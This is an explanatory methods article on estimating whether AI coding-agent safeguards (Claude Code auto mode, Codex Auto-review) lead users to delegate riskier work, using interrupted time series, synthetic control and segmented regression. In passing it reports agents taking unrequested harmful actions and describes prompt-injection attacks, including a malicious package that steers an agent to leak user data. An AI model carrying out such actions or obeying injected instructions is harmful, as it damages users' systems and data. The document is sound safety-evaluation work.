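# Measuring user responses to an AI agent safeguard that ships to everyone at once: interrupted time series and synthetic control

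## The problem: judging a safeguard that everyone received on the same day

Companies often release a new safety feature for an AI agent to every user on the same day. The company or an outside researcher may then want to know whether the feature changed people's habits, for example by leading them to give the agent riskier work or stop checking what it does. But no users are left without it to serve as a comparison. Interrupted time series and synthetic control are statistical methods that estimate what users would have done without the feature. Epidemiologists and economists already use them to evaluate laws and health programs that reach a whole population at once.

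### Agents, permission prompts and telemetry

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent in its usage study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling other software or sending messages. A chatbot can draft an email to a customer for a person to send, but an agent with access to the mail account can send it, which Anthropic gives as an example of an irreversible action. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 0.8% were irreversible. The figure is approximate because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not inspect the data by hand.

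The oldest protection is to ask the user first. In Manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt that the user must approve or refuse. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A safeguard here means a product feature meant to stop or limit harmful agent actions. One example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model that reviews most of the agent's proposed actions in the user's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

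Companies track all this through usage telemetry, the records a product sends back to its maker as people use it. Claude Code's records cover how long the agent runs before it stops, how often users interrupt it, and in what share of sessions they let it act without any approval. The samples can be very large, as in one Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, however, the company sees individual requests but cannot reliably group them into sessions, and it cannot tell whether a person later reviews the result.

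### Behavioral offset

A safeguard may change how its users behave. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, describe the general idea that users become less vigilant when a product becomes safer. They drive faster in well-protected cars, or leave the childproof cap off the medicine bottle. In their model, a driver trades safety against speed, and an airbag reduces the harm from a crash at any given speed. The driver can keep all of the new protection, give it all up to drive faster, or do some of each, and could even end up less safe than before. Theory alone cannot determine which of these happens.

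The engineering effect of a safeguard is the fraction by which it would reduce harm if people behaved exactly as before. For early airbags, US government engineers estimated a 20% reduction in injuries. The behavioral offset, or risk compensation, is the part of that protection people lose by taking more risk or watching less closely.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975. He argued that the car safety rules of the 1960s, which made seat belts and other devices compulsory in the United States, had saved drivers but led them to drive more recklessly, so that more pedestrians and cyclists died and total deaths did not fall. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, found his conclusions unwarranted and his theory of driver behavior unsupported. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting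 behaviour*, did find some offset, but the devices' direct safety benefit appeared to be much larger. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" but maintained that his critics dispute only the size of the response, which is true of Crandall and Graham but hardly of Robertson.

Suppose a programmer reads each command before she approves it, and her agent gains a classifier that blocks destructive commands. She has less reason to read every line, and after a few weeks without trouble she may give the agent the password to the company's live database and let it run while she is at lunch. Each step could be sensible, because the classifier stops some dangerous commands and she finishes more work. The extra work has value in itself, and David Henderson's Econlib article on Peltzman makes the same point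 about the time that faster driving saves. But the classifier misses some commands, and she now gives it more chances to miss one that does serious damage.

Indirect evidence suggests that users would respond this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitored an agent varied with how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or short of time they were. A safeguard that makes a task feel less risky should therefore reduce monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related tendency, automation bias, in which people who oversee an AI system trust it more than they should. Neither source measured what users did after a safeguard arrived.

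Someone who already approves 97 prompts in 100 has little review left to give up at the prompt. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session, and the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. If ordinary users are as inattentive, any offset is more likely to appear in the work they hand over or in the other oversight they still exercise. They do have some of that oversight to lose, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and experienced users interrupt the agent in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

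### The counterfactual, and why before-and-after fails

A safeguard's effect on a metric is the difference between the value observed after launch and the counterfactual, which is the value the metric would have had if the safeguard had not shipped. Peltzman began his study by asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the seat-belt rules. Half a century later, car-safety research still struggles to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, blame much of its trouble on the lack of a valid counterfactual, since drivers adapt to whatever protects them and most data sets record only the trips that ended in a crash.

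The simplest estimate of the counterfactual is the metric's value before launch. This works only if the metric would have stayed the same without the safeguard, which is rarely true for AI agents.

Claude Code users can write an allow-rule, a standing permission that lets certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, two months before auto mode became the default, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for Bash, the program that runs their typed commands, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. If that growth continued for twenty weeks, the average for the second ten weeks would be about 10 points higher than the average for the first ten. An analyst who compared the two halves would find a rise of about 10 points in delegation even if nothing had shipped at the midpoint.

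The error can also run the other way and hide a real offset. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. It also reported that the user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If a hypothetical product's users all did so in 40% of sessions, and its user base doubled with newcomers who did so in 20% and used it equally often, the overall share would drop to 30% without any individual becoming more careful. Even if a safeguard launched that month had made every existing user noticeably bolder, the average could still have fallen.

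### Why everyone gets it at once, and what that costs

The clean solution would be for a company to give the safeguard to a random half of its users and compare the two halves over the same dates. Both halves would experience the same holidays, model releases and news, so the half without the safeguard would provide the counterfactual, apart from chance differences.

Companies often have good reasons not to hold out a control group. If the safeguard closes a hole that attackers can use, a holdout leaves some customers exposed, and they would have a fair complaint. Members of one team who see different prompts for the same command also cannot easily share instructions, and support staff have to work out which version each caller has. In other cases the safeguard already exists as an option, and the company changes only the default. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the starting mode for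 new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from Manual mode to auto mode. Users who had pinned another mode kept it, and Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in for the time being.

Comparing people who chose the safeguard early with people who did not can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Winston and colleagues used survey answers and accident records for 1,307 drivers in Washington State to study who buys safer cars, and found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire airbags and antilock brakes. Comparing cars with and without airbags therefore partly compares careful people with careless ones. The same caution applies to one of Anthropic's own figures. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the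 user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional then, so some of the gap may be due to the classifier and some to differences in which people, employers and tasks had moved to auto mode.

Experiments with paid testers avoid self-selection but don't capture the behavior in question. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, few of which the human reviewers had caught. That is evidence about the engineering effect, but the testers worked in a purpose-built environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they had no chance to hand over more of their work to the agent in the following weeks. Maheshri and Winston make the same objection to driving studies in controlled settings, where drivers face no physical or financial risk and therefore no trade-off that would produce an offset.

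When no users are held back, the analyst must make an assumption either about a comparison group or about how the treated group would have developed without the safeguard. *Forecasted Treatment Effects* (Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner, 2024) describes this choice for policies that reach everyone.

### Two ways to estimate the missing group

Interrupted time series takes the second approach. The analyst records a metric at regular intervals before the launch, projects its trend past the launch date, and estimates the effect as the gap between the projection and the actual values. For the allow-rule share, the analyst would compare the value ten weeks after June with the roughly 59.5% projected from the old trend, not with the 49.5% last measured. Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend the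 design for measures that reach a whole population at a clearly defined time. A change of default on a known date fits that description, as did Britain's seat-belt law of 1983.

The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the safeguard. Botosaru and colleagues make this more exact by allowing the forecast to be wrong for individual users, provided that the errors average out to zero. An unforeseeable shock that affects all users together does not average out, so the method counts it as part of the effect. Anthropic's data contain a likely example. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps at model releases. From mid-January it fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects that the causes were an influx of new users and the return from holiday projects to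 more tightly defined work. An analyst who had projected the autumn growth into February would have found a drop in delegation and could have credited it to any safeguard that shipped in between. Some trends also cannot continue for long. A share that starts at 49.5% and gains a percentage point a week would pass 100% within a year.

Synthetic control estimates the counterfactual from donors, which are products or user segments without the safeguard. The analyst weights the donors so that their average closely follows the treated product before launch, then uses that average as the counterfactual after launch. In an invented example, users give the agent access to live systems in 40% of sessions on the treated product before launch, 30% on donor A and 55% on donor B. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the 40%. A real application would have to match the product's whole path over many weeks,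 since almost any pair of donors can match a single number. If the donors later reach 34% and 58%, their weighted average is 43.6%. If the treated product is then at 48%, the estimated effect is 4.4 percentage points.

Synthetic control cancels out shocks common to the whole industry, because they move the donors too. The analyst has to assume that donors which moved with the product before launch would have kept doing so without the launch, and that the safeguard did not reach them in any form. Rival coding agents may not meet the second assumption. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already offered a permission mode called Auto-review in July 2026, so its users may already have had a similar safeguard when Claude Code changed its default. The launch can also push people from one product to another, which changes the mix of users in both.

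## Defining the offset and choosing metrics that keep their meaning after launch

In the invented donor example, users gave the agent access to live systems in 48% of sessions, compared with the 43.6% predicted from the donors. That gap measures the change in behavior, but to calculate how much protection users gave up, the analyst also needs to know how strong the safeguard is, because it covers the extra risky sessions as well as the ones expected without it.

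### From riskier behavior to lost protection

The harm an agent causes in a month equals the number of exposures times the average harm per exposure. An exposure is any occasion for harm that the analyst chooses to count, such as a session in which the agent can reach production (the live systems that customers depend on). If the month would have had N exposures and an average harm of h per exposure without the safeguard, the counterfactual harm is N × h.

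The safeguard removes a fraction e of that harm, which is its engineering effect. If users respond by handing over more risky work, exposures grow by a fraction g. If they also watch less closely, they miss some harmful actions that they used to stop, and harm per exposure grows by a fraction v. The harm that remains is

N(1 + g) × h(1 + v) × (1 − e)

Dividing this by N × h and subtracting the result from 1 gives the realized reduction, the fraction of harm that the safeguard removes once users have responded to it:

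R = 1 − (1 − e)(1 + g)(1 + v)

If nobody responds, g and v are zero and R equals e. The offset share is the part of the engineering effect that users lose:

offset share = 1 − R/e

In an invented example, a product would have 100 harmful incidents in a month without a classifier, and the classifier would cut them by 60% (e = 0.60), to 40, if users' habits stayed the same. If users instead take on 13% more risky exposure (g = 0.13) but watch the agent as closely as before (v = 0), the count is 45.2, a realized reduction of 54.8%. The extra exposure adds 5.2 incidents, which is 8.7% of the 60 that the classifier would have prevented. This percentage is the offset share.

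The loss is smaller than 13% because the classifier also screens the additional work. When v is zero, the offset share simplifies to g(1 − e)/e, so the same change in behavior offsets more of the benefit when the safeguard is weak. If early airbags were 20% effective, as government engineers estimated, 13% more exposure would have offset 52% of their benefit.

The result is also sensitive to v. If the users in the invented case also let through 10% more harm per exposure, the realized reduction falls to 50.3% and the offset share nearly doubles, to 16.2%. Setting v to zero is therefore optimistic. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who said they gave agents more autonomy also said they approved actions without close review more often. The survey can't establish causation, but it suggests that g and v may rise together.

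The offset g is growth relative to the counterfactual. In the donor example, g is 0.10, since 48 is 10% more than 43.6. Entering the gap of 4.4 percentage points as 0.044 would understate the offset by more than half. The extra exposures may also be more harmful than average if users were saving their most dangerous work until a safeguard arrived. Harm per exposure would then rise even though nobody had stopped watching. Weighting each exposure by the damage it could do would correctly include that rise in g.

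The analyst must also decide whether to count total harm or harm per unit of work. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Those customers chose auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole increase. If it did, and risky exposure also grew by 25%, then with e at 0.60 total harm would fall by 50%, an offset share of 16.7%, while harm per pull request would still fall by 60%. The total matters more to someone whose data the agent might delete, but a company that would have had the extra work done some other way has good reason to look at the rate.

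### How much extra risk would cancel the gain

A safeguard breaks even when the extra exposure wipes out its whole benefit. With v at zero, that happens when (1 − e)(1 + g) = 1, which gives

break-even g = e/(1 − e)

For the invented classifier, the break-even g is 1.5, so users would have to take on 150% more risky exposure (2.5 times as much) before harm returned to its old level. Dividing the actual g by the break-even g gives the offset share again (0.13/1.5 = 8.7%).

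Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers provides measured values for e. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. The study changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the planted commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands.

People let through 910 dangerous commands, and the classifier let through 116. In auto mode the classifier replaces the person at the prompt, so the engineering effect is the drop from 910 to 116, or 87%. The 89% that the classifier blocked would be the right figure only for users who had no review before. Exposure would have to reach about 7.8 times its former level (910/116) before the classifier let through as many dangerous commands as people had.

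The overlap between the two sets of decisions is relevant to v. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. If a product kept both checks, 110 commands would have passed, instead of the 116 that the classifier alone allowed. If users of that product then stopped reading prompts altogether, harm would rise by only about 5%, because the people in this test rarely caught what the classifier missed.

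Human fatigue barely affects the break-even point either. Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. The break-even multiple is 7.5 with the early human rate and 8.6 with the later one. It depends far more on the classifier's miss rate.

That miss rate may not hold in ordinary use. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands, which are probably the easiest for a classifier to recognize. Whether deleting a folder does harm often depends on facts outside the command, such as whether anyone has a backup. Simon Willison, a programmer who considers auto mode better than constant prompts, discussed the results on his blog in August 2026 and asked for more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to fetch model files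 before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the program that fetches the files sends the user's data to an attacker.

Developers might also do better than the testers did, because they know which database matters on their own projects. If, hypothetically, people in real work stopped 50% of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 60%, people would let through 50 in every 100 and the classifier 40. A 25% rise in exposure would then cancel the gain. The 7.8 is therefore correct for the test but a weak guide to the break-even point in real traffic. It also weights all misses equally, though one deleted customer database can do more harm than a hundred lost scratch files.

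OpenAI has also had to rely on constructed cases. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer in Codex, a separate agent that decides on risky actions in the user's place. The team tested its safety on synthetic cases because the company's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In a test covering running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data, the reviewer stopped 99.3% of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. When the team added destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Changing the test set therefore raised the miss rate fourteenfold, from 0.7% to 9.8%. The team explains that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

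A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives another value for e. It covered 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times against several models. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex ran with no reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review on. This is an engineering effect of 69% compared with no check, and a break-even multiple of 3.3. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review, so these figures may be out of date. The same test yields no useful e for Claude models, because attacks on them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without a classifier, which left almost nothing for auto mode to prevent.

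| Safeguard and source of e | Engineering effect | Break-even growth in exposure | Offset share if exposure grows by 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early airbags, official estimate for injuries | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Invented classifier | 60% | 150% | 8.7% |
| Codex Auto-review, prompt injection | 69% | 226% | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, planted commands | 87% | 684% | 1.9% |

### Why the flagged sessions do not measure offset

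Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions seems to supply R, the value missing from the calculation, because it comes from real use. The rate of serious harm was 62% lower in auto mode than under manual approval (2.4% against 6.3%). Using 62% as R and the 87% from the tester study as e gives an offset share of 29%. Users would have had to triple their risky exposure to produce an offset that large.

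The calculation is invalid, so the 29% is not evidence of how users responded. The two percentages come from different people facing different dangers, so e could well have been 62% for the flagged sessions with no offset. The flagged-session figures also compare two groups in the same two months, whereas an offset is a change in what people do because they received the safeguard.

The denominator is a separate problem because the rates cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. If those systems flagged, hypothetically, 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, there would be 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 under manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then have more harm per session despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. This reversal happens whenever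 auto-mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Anthropic's article does not give the flagging rates.

The grading would also miss part of an offset. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for severity, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and again for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Anthropic counted only harm that users had not explicitly requested, which suits its purpose of measuring how often the agent oversteps. But users who feel safer may start explicitly requesting riskier actions, and the count would exclude harm from those requests.

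### Metrics that move when no user has changed

To estimate g and v, the analyst needs to follow behavior across the launch, but many of the obvious metrics lose their meaning that day. For example, a safeguard that takes over approvals removes the prompts that an approval metric depends on. The resulting change in the metric is mechanical rather than behavioral, because it would occur even if every user went on exactly as before.

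Trębacz and colleagues show how large the mechanical change can be in a snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act freely, and has to ask before it does anything outside. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so prompts to users fell from 720 to 3. The team calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the task and the configuration, but a fall of more than 99% would hide any behavioral change.

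The approval rate is also misleading, because it can change at launch even when the users have not. If these users accepted 97% of their prompts before launch, the rate for Claude Code, they refused about 22 of the 720. After launch they see three prompts, each for an action that the reviewer has already denied. If they refuse two of the three, their approval rate drops to 33%, and they seem to have become far stricter. If an analyst also counts the reviewer's decisions, the rate rises to 99%, and the users seem to have become slightly more lax.

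Claude Code has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Its users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, and auto mode removes most of the prompts while leaving the plans. Suppose a user saw 50 prompts for every plan before launch and sees one for every plan afterwards. (Both ratios are invented.) The share of all requests the user accepts would fall from 96% to 79%, with no change in how they treat either kind. If the user also became less careful and rejected only 30% of plans, the share would still fall by about 13 points, to 83.5%.

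A pooled approval rate averages the rates for each kind of request, weighted by how common each kind is. The launch changes these weights, so the pooled rate can move even without an offset, which would change the rates themselves. The analyst should calculate each rate separately and compare only the kinds of request that exist both before and after the launch. In Claude Code these include plans and the prompts that users force with their own "ask" rules, which auto mode respects, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In Codex they include requests to operate other applications through Computer Use, which still go directly to the user, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains.

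Requests for the same kind of permission can differ a good deal in risk. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with an agent and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask first. The rating was highest, at 4.65, for sending an email to a professor, which the students could not take back. These are stated preferences from a small group, but they suggest that a shift toward riskier requests would by itself lower the approval rate. The meaning of a plan approval also changes somewhat. Where auto mode is available, one of the buttons that accepts a plan also switches the session into auto mode, so a user who accepts plans as often as before may be delegating more each time.

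Several delegation metrics also lose their meaning after launch. The share of sessions that run without human approval, which Anthropic used to show that people delegate more with experience, jumps as soon as new sessions start in auto mode. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about a percentage point a week in June 2026, but people write these rules to avoid prompts, and auto mode removes most prompts. Growth would probably slow, and an analyst who had projected the old trend would mistake the slowdown for greater caution among users. Auto mode also ignores the broadest rules while it is running but leaves them in users' settings, so a count of users who have such rules includes many whose rules have no effect.

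Activity counts can rise simply because they include the safeguard's own activity. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer described a dashboard with 12,092 turns in the past month, far more of them from the reviewer than from the models the customer's team had selected. If an analyst measured exposure in turns, the reviewer's turns would appear as growth in g.

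An analyst can estimate the mechanical change by replaying old logs under the new rules. This means running the classifier over sessions from before the launch, counting the prompts that would have remained and recalculating the metric. The difference between the original and replayed values is mechanical. The difference between the replayed value and the one observed after launch may be behavioral, but it also includes the trend and the effects of every other change to the product. A replay cannot reproduce what the agent would have done after a denial. Codex finds another acceptable solution in more than half of such cases, which leads to further actions that are not in the old logs.

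### Metrics that survive the launch

Metrics that the safeguard does not directly affect are safer. One is interruptions per agent-hour, the number of times users stop the agent of their own accord divided by the hours the agent spends working. The classifier cannot produce a user interruption, so a fall in the rate may mean that people are watching less.

The time used to calculate the interruption rate has to exclude time spent waiting for approval. Suppose that in one hour an agent works for 40 minutes, waits 20 minutes for answers and is interrupted twice. Without the prompts, the same work and interruptions would take 40 minutes, and a rate based on total time would rise from two an hour to three. Even when waiting time is excluded, the rate can change while users remain equally vigilant. A better model needs fewer interruptions, which lowers the rate. A user who used to refuse an action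 at the prompt may now stop the agent instead, which raises it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the higher interruption rate of experienced users, since people who approve every step seldom need to step in later.

The share of sessions with production access comes closest to g. For each session, the analyst records whether the agent could reach live systems, for example because it held a working password. The analyst should record access rather than completed actions because auto mode's classifier blocks production deployments and database migrations by default, so completed deployments could fall even while users grant more access. The metric doesn't capture how the agent used the access or for how long. If agents run for longer without stopping, one session may hold the work that used to fill three, and the share of agent-hours with production access would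 then be the better choice. Neither metric captures risks outside production, such as an agent posting a private document on a public site.

A frozen risk grader covers more kinds of risk. This is an AI model with a fixed version and fixed instructions that scores how much damage each stored session, from before or after the launch, could have done. Anthropic's severity scale could serve as a starting point, but the grader should score the work the user handed over, whether or not harm followed. Otherwise exposure would look lower whenever the classifier prevented harm.

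The grader's version has to stay fixed because a stricter version would make later sessions look riskier. The number of actions that auto mode blocks has the same problem, since Anthropic keeps adding to what the classifier blocks. Claude Code version 2.1.257 added several categories, including requests for a cloud machine's own credentials, and version 2.1.261 added another. Running a frozen copy of the classifier over both periods, without letting it block anything, would avoid this.

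A grader can still misjudge a kind of task that is newer than its instructions. It may also recognize the later sessions by traces of auto mode in the logs, so the analyst should remove those traces before grading. As a check, people can score a shuffled sample from both periods without knowing the dates. If the grader disagrees with them more often in one period than the other, the comparison is biased.

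None of these metrics measures v directly, because users who are careful in one kind of oversight may not be careful in another. Among the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Asking users how worried they are would not help much. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents had 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review, after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long they had used agents. The range of uncertainty is wide (1.3 to 5.8) and the answers are self-reported, but nothing in them suggests that worried users check more carefully.

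All of the metrics also depend on who is using the product. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, observed 73 students, some of whom could hand tasks to an AI assistant, on a website for managing posts and user accounts. Differences between individuals accounted for roughly half of the variation in how much they used the assistant, far more than differences between tasks. An influx of new users can therefore change a delegation metric substantially. Following only people who used the product before launch avoids this problem, but they delegate more as they gain experience. Comparing users at equal experience avoids both problems, for instance by setting the tenth week of people who joined well before the launch against the tenth week of those who joined after it.

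Published telemetry shows that some of these quantities were changing well before auto mode became the default. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%, compared with 97% in August, so the share of refusals more than halved in under five months. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer objectionable requests, or the two figures may cover different kinds of sessions. Anthropic also found that over seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half while people turned more to deploying and running code. That shift probably raised exposure regardless of any safeguard. The approval, allow-rule and flagged-session figures all predate August 14, 2026, so they describe the starting point, not the response.

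An outside company can collect some of this data on its own developers if it starts recording before launch. Claude Code can export a log whose decision_source field, according to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, distinguishes decisions that came from a settings file from those the user made. The analyst should check which value a classifier's decision receives before using the field to separate the two. The export is off until someone turns it on, and by default it leaves out what users typed and the details of each action, according to Elastic, a company that sells software for searching logs. A risk grader needs those details, so a company that begins to record them only after launch has no earlier sessions to score.

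## Fitting a segmented regression to the metric

A segmented regression fits one straight line to a metric's weekly values before the launch and a second line to the values after it. The first line, extended past the launch date, is the counterfactual. The example below uses the share of sessions with production access, the metric closest to g.

### The model and an invented series

The model for the metric Y in week t is

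Y(t) = b0 + b1 t + b2 D + b3 (t − T) D + error

T is the week of the launch. D equals 0 before week T and 1 from week T on, so the terms with b2 and b3 are zero before the launch. During that period, the line starts at b0 in week 0 and rises by b1 each week. At the launch the metric jumps by b2, the level change. From then on it grows by b1 + b3 a week, so b3 is the slope change. The error is whatever else moved the metric that week, such as a public holiday or a popular video about a new way to use the agent.

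The counterfactual in any week after launch is b0 + b1 t. The effect is the rest of the fitted line, b2 + b3 (t − T).

Suppose an analyst has 52 weeks of data on the share of sessions with production access, and the safeguard ships in week 41. In this invented series, b0 is 10.0%, b1 is 0.05 percentage points a week, b2 is 1.2 points and b3 is 0.04 points a week.

| Week | Counterfactual | Line after launch | Effect | Effect as a share of the counterfactual |
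|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 12.05% | 13.25% | 1.20 points | 10.0% |
| 46 | 12.30% | 13.70% | 1.40 points | 11.4% |
| 52 | 12.60% | 14.24% | 1.64 points | 13.0% |

The 13.0% in the last row is the g of 0.13 that reduced the invented classifier's benefit by 8.7%. Measured in launch week, g would be 0.10 and the reduction 6.6%, so an offset is hard to interpret without the date it refers to.

The two effect terms roughly match two kinds of response. A programmer who gives the agent her database password on launch day adds to b2, while one who does so after three weeks without incident adds to b3. But *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) points out that a term like b3 could equally reflect a trend that was never linear. If delegation was already speeding up before the launch, the post-launch line will be steeper than the pre-launch one even if the safeguard changed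 nobody's habits.

A plain before-and-after comparison does much worse. The metric averages 11.025% over weeks 1 to 40 and 13.745% over weeks 41 to 52, a difference of 2.72 points, but the true average effect over those last twelve weeks is 1.42 points. The other 1.30 points come from the earlier trend, because the metric was already rising by 0.05 points a week and the midpoints of the two periods are 26 weeks apart. For the invented classifier, the plain comparison gives an offset share of 16.4%, while the true share is 7.7%.

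### The coding trap

To fit the model, the analyst gives the software a column for each term. The column for b3 should hold t − T after the launch, so that it reads 0 in week 41, 1 in week 42 and so on. Many analysts multiply D by t instead, so that the column reads 41, 42 and upwards:

Y(t) = b0 + b1 t + c D + b3 t D + error

Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, show that this is the same model. It draws the same two lines and gives the same b0, b1 and b3. Only the coefficient on D changes, to

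c = b2 − b3 T

In the invented series, c is 1.2 − 0.04 × 41 = −0.44. An analyst who reads c as the level change will report that access to production fell by 0.44 points when the safeguard arrived, although it rose by 1.2. The −0.44 is the gap between the two lines at week 0, with the second line extended back over the 41 weeks before the safeguard. Adding b3 × 41 to c gives the correct 1.2.

When the slope barely changes, the two coefficients are close and the mistake is harder to see. Wang and colleagues refitted the regression to monthly rates of acute coronary episodes in Sicily, which banned smoking in indoor public places in January 2005. They estimated an immediate drop of 0.25 per 1,000, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.08. The coefficient on D under the second coding was similar, at −0.29, but its standard error was 0.22. Someone who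 mistook it for the level change would have concluded that the ban had no detectable immediate effect.

The error is widespread. Xiao, Augusto and Wagenaar (2020) call it common in the subtitle of *Reflection on modern methods*. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a corrigendum to their 2016 tutorial on interrupted time series because its formula could lead readers to misinterpret the parameters. The survey *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* covered 153 studies of drug use. Only 60 printed their model and explained its coefficients, and 15 misread the level change in this way. Some of the 15 may have run a correct analysis and written down the wrong formula, but a reader can't tell.

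### How uncertain the estimates are

Real series scatter around their fitted lines, so suppose the weekly values in the invented series do too, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (also invented). If each week's error were independent of the previous week's, the formulas in Wang and colleagues would give 95% intervals of about 0.6 to 1.8 points for the level change of 1.2 and −0.05 to 0.13 for the slope change of 0.04. The analyst could therefore be fairly sure that delegation jumped, but could not say whether it then grew faster or slower than before.

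The slope is uncertain because only twelve weeks follow the launch. Wang and colleagues show that in ordinary regression, the line before the launch depends only on the earlier weeks, and the slope after it only on the later ones. Here the twelve later weeks account for 97% of the variance of the slope change. Adding another year of data from before the launch would hardly narrow the interval, but waiting three more months would narrow it a great deal.

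The estimated effect in week 52 is more precise, at 1.64 points with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.4. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the weeks are unrelated.

### Why neighboring weeks share information

If a popular new model draws people into bolder work, the share of sessions with production access will probably stay above its line for several weeks. Autocorrelation is this tendency of neighboring points to resemble each other. Most studies of the problem use a simple version, in which each week's error is a fixed fraction of the previous week's error plus fresh noise:

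error(t) = ρ × error(t − 1) + noise

If ρ is 0.6, a shock that raises the metric by 1 point still raises it by 0.6 points a week later, 0.36 after two weeks and 0.22 after three.

When adjacent weeks are correlated, a run of high weeks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weeks partly repeat one another. For the average of a long series, n points carry about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between adjacent points. Forty weeks with a correlation of 0.6 carry about as much information as ten independent ones, so the standard error of the average is about twice what a formula for independent points gives.

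The same thing happens to the effect in week 52. If ρ is 0.6 in the invented series, the true standard error is about 1.8 times the one calculated by assuming independence, and the interval widens from 0.9–2.4 points to about 0.4–2.9. The range for g is then 3% to 23%, and the range for the loss of the invented classifier's protection is 2% to 15%. The estimate stays at 1.64 points. Autocorrelation of this kind doesn't bias the estimate, but ignoring it makes the interval too narrow.

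Having many sessions each week does little to help with this. If the 12% share is calculated from 50,000 independent sessions a week, sampling error in the weekly value is only about 0.15 points. Most of the 0.5-point scatter would then come from events that affect many users at once, and their effect on the estimates shrinks only with more weeks of data.

### Five ways to handle it

The starting point is ordinary least squares (OLS), which fits the lines that minimize the sum of squared residuals. It then computes standard errors as if the weeks were independent.

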